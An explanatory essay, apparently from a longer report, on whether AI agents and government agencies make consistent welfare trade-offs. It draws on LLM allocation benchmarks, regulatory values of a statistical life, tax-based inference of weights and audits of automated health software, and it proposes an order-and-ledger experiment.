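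Actions in a game are hard to interpret because they depend on more than preferences. An agent that takes too much from a shared resource may give little weight to the others' welfare, or it may fail to plan beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the models' preferences together with how far ahead they planned, how precisely they chose, and how often they repeated their last action.

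The weights from the standard tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. The models' actions therefore seem to reflect some stable priorities, which questions that measure one preference at a time can miss. For the charity, this suggests testing an agent on realistic allocations where severity, numbers and cost conflict, instead of asking about each separately.

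Changing a model's stated preferences may not close the gap between them and its choices either. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. On open-ended questions, the model chose its own highest-valued option 36.6 percent of the time before the training and 30.0 percent of the time afterwards.

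## Simulated runs of many allocation decisions

In most experiments on language models, researchers ask separate questions, so one answer doesn't affect the next. An agent that hands out care or work changes the situation it will face later, because each decision adds to what somebody already has. To test whether such an agent stays consistent, researchers have to follow it through a long run of linked decisions.

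### A mayor and twelve workers

The most detailed simulation is the benchmark in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, from October 2025. An LLM plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 workers, each a smaller LLM. The tasks are mathematics problems and factual questions that take several steps to answer. Workers earn a commission for every task they receive, even if they get it wrong, so the benchmark measures a worker's welfare by the number of tasks it receives.

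At the start, the mayor sees how each worker scored on standard tests. In each round it reads a task, writes its reasoning and picks a worker, then receives the result and updated figures for the whole town. If the worker fails, the mayor can give the same task to another one. There are 63 instances of 50 tasks each, and with repeat attempts a run lasts about 100 rounds. The designers grouped the tasks so that the same workers are strongest throughout an instance. The mayor therefore has to choose between efficiency, which favours those workers, and equality.

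The measure of efficiency is return on investment (ROI), the total reward for correct answers divided by the total cost of answering. The measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which compares every worker with every other:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the number of tasks worker i has received, n is the number of workers and x̄ is the average number of tasks. Suppose four workers have 1, 1, 2 and 4 tasks. The differences, counting each pair in both directions, add up to 20, and 2n²x̄ is 2 × 16 × 2 = 64, so the Gini coefficient is 20/64 ≈ 0.31. If everyone had 2 tasks it would be 0, and if one worker had all 8 it would be 0.75. With 12 workers the maximum is 11/12.

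The mayor's score is (1 − Gini) × ROI. The table compares the best and worst of the 20 models with four simple rules.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | ROI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule: the worker with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule: a worker with one of the highest ROIs | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
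| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Mixed rule: a worker in the top half by ROI | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, presumably because the designers averaged them over the 63 instances.)

Two of the simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

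Inferring a model's welfare weights from how it shared out the work is risky, because a model may value output and still misjudge who produces it. The designers conclude that most models lean towards utilitarianism, because they favour output over equality. Every model did share out the work less equally than random choice did, but the highest ROI that any model achieved was 69.46, which is 57 percent of what the efficiency rule achieved. A competent utilitarian would have got much more output from such an unequal distribution. Some models seem to have relied on the wrong information. Grok 4's assignments, for example, followed the test scores it saw at the start (a correlation of 0.88) much more closely than the ROI that workers achieved during the run (0.26).

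### What the mayor could remember

To keep the prompts short, the designers showed the mayor only its three most recent turns. But the feedback after each round also included the current Gini coefficient and a table of every worker's number of tasks, success rate and ROI. The mayor lacked only the older cases and its reasons for deciding them as it did, so forgetting who had already received work probably doesn't explain why it shared work unequally. The fairness rule uses only the number of tasks and, to break ties, ROI, so every model had the information it needed to follow the rule and score 36.46.

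Forgotten totals therefore cannot explain the low scores. The designers never tested the models without the ledger, so how much it helped is still unclear. Because of the short memory, a mayor that promised a worker in round 10 that they would get the next easy task would have no record of the promise by round 20.

### Shorter reasoning and social pressure

The designers also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing. When the mayor had to give its reasons in one short sentence, inequality rose for eight of the nine. The designers describe this as a shift towards efficiency, but in their figures ROI fell for four of the nine models, all of which also shared the work less equally. For HunYuan-TurboS, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while ROI fell from 69 to 47. Less reasoning seems to have made some models worse at allocating work rather than more committed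 to utilitarianism.

In another test, the designers added social pressure to the instructions of ten models. One version threatened the mayor with dismissal if it was unfair, and another promised that fairness would strengthen its position. Each raised 1 − Gini by 0.08 on average and lowered ROI by 6 to 7 points. Two gentler appeals, which presented fairness as a principle of justice or a shared team value, raised 1 − Gini by only 0.02 to 0.03. The designers conclude that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. However, the threat and the promise both began with the order "You must be fair", which the gentler appeals lacked, and that order alone may explain the difference.

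An extra sentence changed how much output the mayor gave up for equality. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to the threat, which raised its 1 − Gini by 0.23 and lowered its ROI by 18 points. Two copies of one model with slightly different instructions could therefore apply different welfare weights and undo each other's decisions at a loss, like the two copies that disagreed about children and adults.

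### Balance is not consistency

The benchmark's score rewards balance, but a balanced result doesn't show that the mayor applied consistent weights. Random choice, which follows no ranking of outcomes, outscored most of the models. A mayor that gave every task to the most productive worker would be perfectly consistent, but its Gini coefficient would be 11/12, so its score would be a twelfth of its ROI. It would need an ROI of more than 330 to match random choice.

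A test of consistency would have to compare individual assignments. Suppose the mayor gives a task to a worker with four tasks and a high success rate instead of a worker with two tasks and a lower success rate. If it makes the opposite choice in another run with everyone's figures the same, no single ranking explains both decisions. The designers report no such test, which would require many runs that start from the same totals.

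### Dividing a national budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had models make much larger allocations, but only one at a time. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Each model divided each country's budget six times, producing 48 separate budgets.

On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent of the budget in Spain and 14 percent in Germany, whereas real European governments spend 40 to 45 percent of their social budgets on them. Housing got more than 8 percent, compared with about 2 percent in reality. The task probably explains part of these differences. In the real figures, pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing take up more than 90 percent of the money, but the models also had to pay for education, justice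 and the environment. The prompt also highlighted problems such as the housing crisis.

Variation between identical requests measures consistency more directly. DeepSeek allocated between 7 and 24 percent of $390 billion to health in Spain, or $27 billion to $94 billion. Claude always allocated 24 to 26 percent to pensions in Spain, but its allocation to pensions in Germany ranged from 15 to 26 percent. A model's allocations may therefore be stable in one setting but vary widely in a very similar one.

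GARP would not detect this instability, because neither the budget nor the costs changed between requests. But a government that asked for a new budget every year and followed it might build hospitals one year and close them the next. Budget shares also aren't welfare weights, because they don't show how much benefit the money buys.

### Dilemmas that escalate

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 3,302 stories with five dilemmas each. In one story, a person short of money finds a wallet. They must decide whether to return it, then whether to hand it to a stranger who promises to return it, and later whether to give it up under threat. From the second dilemma onwards, the prompt also included the earlier dilemmas and the model's own choices. The researchers used three LLMs to label each option with a value,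 such as care or loyalty, and tracked how often each model chose each value.

The models mostly kept the same broad likes and dislikes throughout, but the strength of these changed, and some preferences between two values reversed. Llama 3 chose authority over liberty 62 percent of the time in the first dilemma and 33 percent in the last. The share of times it chose loyalty over sanctity rose from 22 to 59 percent.

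These shifts may be reasonable, because the last dilemma in each story has higher stakes than the first. Each story also continues the same way whatever the model chooses. For example, a model that gives the wallet to the stranger in the second dilemma still has it in the third, so it has to make its next decision from a history that contradicts its last one.

The researchers also showed models each dilemma alone and, separately, all five at once. They report that models that saw each dilemma alone tended to choose care and were less coherent across a story, while models that saw all five often held rigidly to one principle. This comes close to testing models with and without a record of earlier decisions, but the dilemmas always came in the same order.

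Wu and colleagues also claim to have found cycles, but their main example is a weak but consistent ranking. DeepSeek chose care over sanctity 59 percent of the time, sanctity over fairness 57 percent, and care over fairness 52 percent. With a second set of labels, GLM-4-Air's choices do form a cycle. It chose self-direction over conformity 65 percent of the time, conformity over stimulation 77 percent, and stimulation over self-direction 80 percent. This is still weak evidence, because each pair of values came from different stories and the researchers don't give the number of comparisons.

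### When the record sways the decision

A record of past decisions can also influence an agent in ways that no fairness rule would justify. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge computer code, online comments and meals. Each model judged the same items both in a new conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. In the main conditions, either 90 percent of the earlier verdicts were "yes" or 90 percent were "no". The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items the model was unsure about, and five verdicts had as much effect as 50.

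Temkit concludes that models drift towards their earlier verdicts. The direction is less certain than the size, because the paper reports a negative average score, which by its definition would mean a drift away from earlier verdicts. The effect could also be close to zero if the 7 percent of answers that the software could not interpret all went against it. But a drift in either direction would be a problem for the health charity, since a borderline patient's chances would depend on who came before.

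*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of past cases separately from their outcomes and found that the two had opposite effects on new decisions. A past approval seems to make another approval more likely, while a strong past applicant makes the present one look weaker. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), models facing the same choice were more likely to choose the moral option after a story in which the past conduct was good. Repeating past behaviour is different from following a fair history-dependent rule, which often requires an agent that has just helped A to help B next.

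The order of events can also affect decisions. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) had models repeatedly decide how much stock to order, in one phase with a high profit margin and another with a low one. Reversing the phases changed the models' later decisions. These findings favour giving an allocator a short table of totals instead of a full transcript. The totals are enough to apply many fair rules, and they contain fewer irrelevant details that could affect the decision.

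### The missing experiment

The next step is to give an allocator the same cases in different orders, with and without a ledger, and test its choices for cycles. No published study appears to have done this. Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two stories within each pair but did not study the order of the pairs, and Nokhiz and colleagues used separate prompts instead of long conversations.

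Other studies from 2026 test models over many rounds without making them allocate to others. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), agents competed for shares of a resource, each for its own benefit. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), models saw ten independent divisions of goods in a row, with their earlier answers in view, and judged only whether their own share was acceptable. *TPvG* (2026) found that models kept more money for themselves in a series of moral decisions than in a single one.

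A researcher could start with 30 cases in which an agent chooses which of two groups to help, with the benefits stated in healthy years. The same few groups would appear repeatedly, and the cases would include loops such as A against B, B against C, and A against C. The agent would decide the cases in one order, in reverse, and in several random orders. It would go through each order under three conditions, seeing either no information about its earlier decisions, a table of each group's running total, or a full transcript.

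If the agent has no record and starts a new conversation for each case, the order of cases cannot affect its answers, because each case's prompt is the same in every run. Any differences between runs must be random. This condition therefore shows how much random variation to expect in the other conditions, and the researcher can test the agent's answers directly for cycles.

With a ledger, the order of the cases can matter even if the agent is perfectly consistent. Suppose the agent follows leximin, as the clinic's ledger agent did. In case 1 it can give 3 healthy years to A or 2 to B. In case 2 it can give 4 to A or 1 to B.

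| Order | First decision | Second decision | Final totals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, then case 2 | 3 to A | 1 to B | 3, 1 |
| Case 2, then case 1 | 4 to A | 2 to B | 4, 2 |

The agent ranks results the same way each time, but both groups do better in the second order because the agent doesn't know which case is coming next. A difference in the final totals is therefore not enough to show that an agent's weights are inconsistent.

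The researcher should instead compare decisions that start from equal totals. If A and B have 6 healthy years each, an agent that cares only about totals should decide the next case the same way whether it last helped A or B. If its answers differ by more than chance, the order of past decisions is affecting them. To test for cycles, the researcher would have the agent choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in separate runs that all start from the same totals. The researcher could also swap two groups' totals in the ledger. An agent that never changed its choices after such swaps would probably be ignoring the ledger.

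The experiment would need a lot of data because the effects may be small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent, it would need about 1,600 answers in each condition. This is feasible, since Temkit collected more than 84,000.

The mayor benchmark would be a convenient place to start because its designers worked out every worker's answer to every task in advance. Anyone replaying the tasks in a new order would need to generate only the mayor's decisions. They could remove the ledger by deleting the Gini coefficient and the column with each worker's number of tasks. They should keep the success rates, which show the mayor who is good at the work.

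## What public records show about implied weights

The amounts governments spend to reduce different risks indicate how much weight they give to different people's lives. Suppose a road safety programme saves one life for every $1 million it spends, and a water treatment programme saves one for every $10 million. Moving $10 million from water to roads would save ten lives and lose one, so nine more people would survive. A government that leaves the money where it is acts as if a death from bad water mattered at least ten times as much as a death on the road.

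That weight is not necessarily a mistake. The $1 million may be an average, and once the government has rebuilt the most dangerous junctions, another $10 million may save hardly anyone. The water programme may protect children, or people who are already badly off. People poisoned by a factory may have a right to protection that a reckless driver lacks. The estimates may be uncertain. Clean water also prevents nonfatal illnesses. People may also fear some deaths more than others. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that people will pay extra to reduce their risk of cancer, perhaps because of the long illness and the dread.

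Each of these reasons should also apply to other decisions. If dread justifies spending ten times as much to prevent a cancer death from water, it should justify a similar premium for a cancer death from asbestos. A government that pays the premium in only one of these cases needs a further reason.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found striking differences between agencies in the cost of saving a life. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Graham et al., 1995) gives the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to limits on industrial chemicals.

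| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, the money that buys one year of life through toxin control would buy about 147 through medicine.

In a 1996 study of 185 of the measures, Tengs and Graham estimated what reallocating the spending could achieve. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder". *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports their two main results, that the same money could save 60,200 more lives a year, or that the country could save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less.

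### A cost is not a choice

Heinzerling, a law professor, objected that many of the measures had never taken effect. This matters for inferring weights because an approval sets a lower limit on the value an agency places on a life, while a refusal sets an upper limit. An agency that requires a measure costing $8 million per life saved and rejects one costing $20 million is consistent if it values a life anywhere between those amounts. It contradicts itself only if it rejects a measure that costs less per life saved than one it requires, and nothing else distinguishes the two.

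Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 study were toxin controls, and no regulator implemented any of the nine. The most expensive, which would have limited chloroform from paper mills at a cost of $99 billion per life-year, was never even proposed. One would expect a consistent agency to refuse to pay that much.

The same problem affects the figure of 60,200 lives. EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study. Yet Tengs testified that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of all 185 measures. It must therefore have treated at least 59 of the other 79 environmental measures as partly or fully in force. She explained that experts interviewed for the study had said some controls might be in use even without a rule. Heinzerling thought it unlikely that firms would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. If they didn't, the study reallocated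 money that nobody was spending.

Some measures also appear more than once, with very different costs. One estimate for controlling arsenic at glass plants is $2.3 million per life-year and another is $51 million. Two officials who valued life equally could therefore make opposite decisions about the same rule if they trusted different analysts. A summary by the think tank NCPA gives a cost of $5.4 million per life-year for controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, a type of control that appears five times in the 1996 study.

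Heinzerling's remaining objections are that the studies left out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems, counted years of life instead of lives, and discounted each future year by 5 percent for every year of delay. The table shows how much the last two choices matter for two invented measures that each cost $10 million and prevent one death. The first saves a 35-year-old who would live another 42 years. The second prevents a cancer death 30 years from now and adds ten years to that person's life.

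| | Accident now | Cancer in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per life | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per life-year | $0.24 million | $1 million |
| Cost per discounted life-year | $0.57 million | $5.6 million |

The two measures cost the same per life saved, but the cancer measure costs about ten times as much per discounted life-year. Tengs defended discounting by arguing that, without it, a government would always do better to bank its money and save more lives later. Heinzerling replied that pollution control can't wait because the exposure happens now. Whoever is right, part of the gap between medicine and toxin control comes from weights that the analysts chose, so not all of it can be evidence about the government's weights.

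Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, answered each of the criticisms and maintained that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save additional lives. That general argument is hard to dispute, but the figure of 60,200 is much less certain. The figure was also never a good reason to blame environmental regulators because, by Heinzerling's account, moving money within EPA would have produced less than 2 percent of the gain, and more than half would have come from medicine.

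### Official values of a statistical life

American agencies also publish the value of a statistical life they intend to use. This is the total a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. In EPA's example, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is the $10 million they would pay in total.

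The Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it has since updated. For deaths prevented in 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) value as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (The Daily Beast, 2026) puts the updated figure at roughly $11.7 million.

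These differences are large enough to cause waste. If DOT requires a measure that costs $14 million per life saved while EPA rejects one that costs $12 million, saving the same number of lives costs $2 million more per life than necessary, even though each agency applied its own value correctly. The gap also has no obvious basis in the risks themselves, because EPA's value used to be higher. In 2009, DOT used $6.0 million and EPA nearly $7.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

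Still, a difference of about a fifth is tiny compared with the differences in cost per life-year that Tengs and her colleagues found. Graham and Vaupel concluded that, within a broad range, the value assigned to a life usually doesn't change which policies look worthwhile. Making every agency adopt the same value would therefore remove little of any inconsistency.

In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that set the value per statistical life for a child at $26 million, twice the value for an adult (*Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life*, 2024). The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that other agencies use one value for everyone, that the evidence came from only four surveys, and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. Under the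 guidance, a safety measure costing $20 million per life saved would have been worthwhile for 17-year-olds but not for 18-year-olds. This difference is arbitrary, but it does not make the preferences cyclical, because a single ranking of outcomes can include a sudden drop in value at 18.

HHS has a less visible problem. It uses one value for a life and another for a year of life, which it derives from the first. A 40-year-old has a remaining life expectancy of 40.7 years, which is worth 23.1 years after discounting at 3 percent, and $14.1 million divided by 23.1 is about $611,000. The two values agree for a 40-year-old but not for anyone much older or younger. Suppose one rule would save ten elderly people with 5 discounted years left each, and another would save four 40-year-olds. The first rule has the larger benefit if HHS counts lives ($141 million against about $56 million), but the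 second does if it counts years (about $56 million against $31 million).

| | Ten elderly people | Four 40-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Value counted in lives | $141 million | $56 million |
| Value counted in life-years | $31 million | $56 million |

The first rule is better if analysts count lives, and the second is better if they count years. Kearsley assigns the yearly value to analyses that measure changes in life expectancy, so the ranking can depend on how an analyst measured the benefit. A department that switched between the two methods from case to case could easily produce a cycle.

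EPA recently made its implied weights harder to infer. In a gas turbine rule of 15 January 2026, it announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone while it considers other techniques, though it will still report the emissions reductions. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, quote the agency's reason, that it lacks confidence in the modelling. They object that EPA still reports costs in dollars even though those are uncertain too.

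Leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit total is equivalent to giving it zero weight in that total, but a regulator's decision may not depend on the total. As Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out, the Clean Air Act directs EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits. To learn how much weight EPA gives to deaths from fine particles, a researcher would have to look at which rules it adopts and rejects.

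### Reading weights from a tax system

Economists can infer welfare weights from taxes in a similar way, using the inverse-optimum method. They assume that the existing taxes are the best available and work out which weights would make them so, whereas the usual theory starts with weights and works out the best taxes.

Suppose everyone who earns more than $200,000 pays a 50 percent tax on income above that amount, and these people earn $400,000 on average. If the government raises the rate to 51 percent, each of them pays $2,000 more on average. But they now keep 49 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2 percent less, so they may work less. If their average income falls by 0.5 percent, or $2,000, the government loses about $1,000 in tax per person and gains only about $1,000 per person overall.

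The increase therefore takes $2,000 from a high earner to raise $1,000 for everyone else. If the present rate is the best one, the government must be indifferent to this small change, so it must count a dollar for a high earner as half a dollar of public money. In general, the weight on high earners is

g = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

where τ is the tax rate and e is the percentage by which income falls when people keep 1 percent less of each extra dollar. The number a is average income divided by the part of it above the threshold. In the example a is 2 and e is 0.25, so g is 0.5.

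The implied weight can even be negative. If e were 0.6, the high earner's income would fall by $4,800, and the government would lose $2,400 to collect $2,000. The weight would be −0.2, as if making rich people poorer were good in itself. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro found negative weights for the richest people in France under some plausible assumptions about how much taxes affect work.

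A negative weight could mean that the government wants to harm the rich, but there are simpler explanations. The estimate of e may be too high, or the government may have set the rate without knowing e. It may also have compromised between parties, in which case the taxes were not optimal under anyone's weights.

The method is also a poor test of consistency. Because it assumes that the tax system is optimal, it can fit weights to almost any system, much as a single budget choice can never violate GARP. To test consistency, a researcher would need weights from several years or reforms, and would have to check whether changes in people's welfare could explain the changes in the weights. Sher's theorem shows that if the weights respond to anything else, each reform in a series can count as an improvement even though the series ends at the original tax system.

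### Reading weights from who gets help

Programmes that give some households priority over others provide many more comparisons. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight infer weights from such priorities and apply their method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme.

A policy may put a household first because it gives its members more weight or because they would benefit more. The method tries to separate these two reasons. It first estimates how much each kind of household gains, using a causal forest, a machine learning technique for finding groups in which a programme had different effects. It then turns the priorities into inequalities. For example, if the programme puts a household that would gain 2 units ahead of one that would gain 3, a unit for the first must count at least 1.5 times as much as a unit for the second. Finally, it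 uses a statistical model called an ordinal logit to find the weights that best explain all the priorities together, including weights on different benefits, such as health and education, as well as on different households.

The researchers can then work out what would have happened under other weights, for example if the designers had valued every household equally or cared more about health. This lets a government see what it gives up for its priorities.

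Best-fitting weights can hide inconsistent decisions. Suppose that in one village a programme ranks a large family that would gain 2 units ahead of a small family that would gain 3. In another village, it ranks a small family that would gain 2 ahead of a large family that would also gain 2. The first decision implies that large families count at least 1.5 times as much as small ones, and the second that they count no more than small ones. No fixed weight fits both, but fitting the model would still produce a compromise weight, with the misfit counted as noise. A test of consistency would have to measure how many rankings the fitted weights get wrong and whether errors in the estimated gains could explain them.

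Outsiders can check an organisation's decisions for consistency more easily if it publishes its weights, because they don't have to guess what it was trying to do. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, points out that anyone who chooses one charity over another is implicitly using moral weights. It includes weights in its analyses so that donors can see them and substitute their own. Outsiders can also compare these weights with GiveWell's recommendations.

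### Audits of automated systems

Audits of software often test whether it treats similar people alike, which is different from testing whether its decisions fit one ranking. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors published an audit of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software scored patients by their predicted medical costs, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

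The software's ranking gave less weight to the needs of Black patients, which nobody had intended. A search for cycles would have missed this because the software ranked every patient by a single score, so its ranking was consistent.

The evidence on consistency in AI agents comes from artificial settings. Mazeika, Wasson, Libert and their colleagues questioned language models, and the mayor benchmark used a simulated town. None of these studies tested the log of a deployed agent allocating real money or care, so they cannot show whether such an agent's decisions would fit a single ranking.

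Most public records contain too little information to show whether an agent's welfare trade-offs are consistent. A log would need to list the options the agent rejected as well as the one it chose, because otherwise nobody can tell what the agent gave up. It should also keep the agent's original estimates of each option's good and bad effects, since a later correction could make a sensible decision look inconsistent. If the agent takes past allocations into account, the log must include each group's running total. It should also identify the version of the model and its instructions, so that an auditor doesn't mistake an update for a contradiction.
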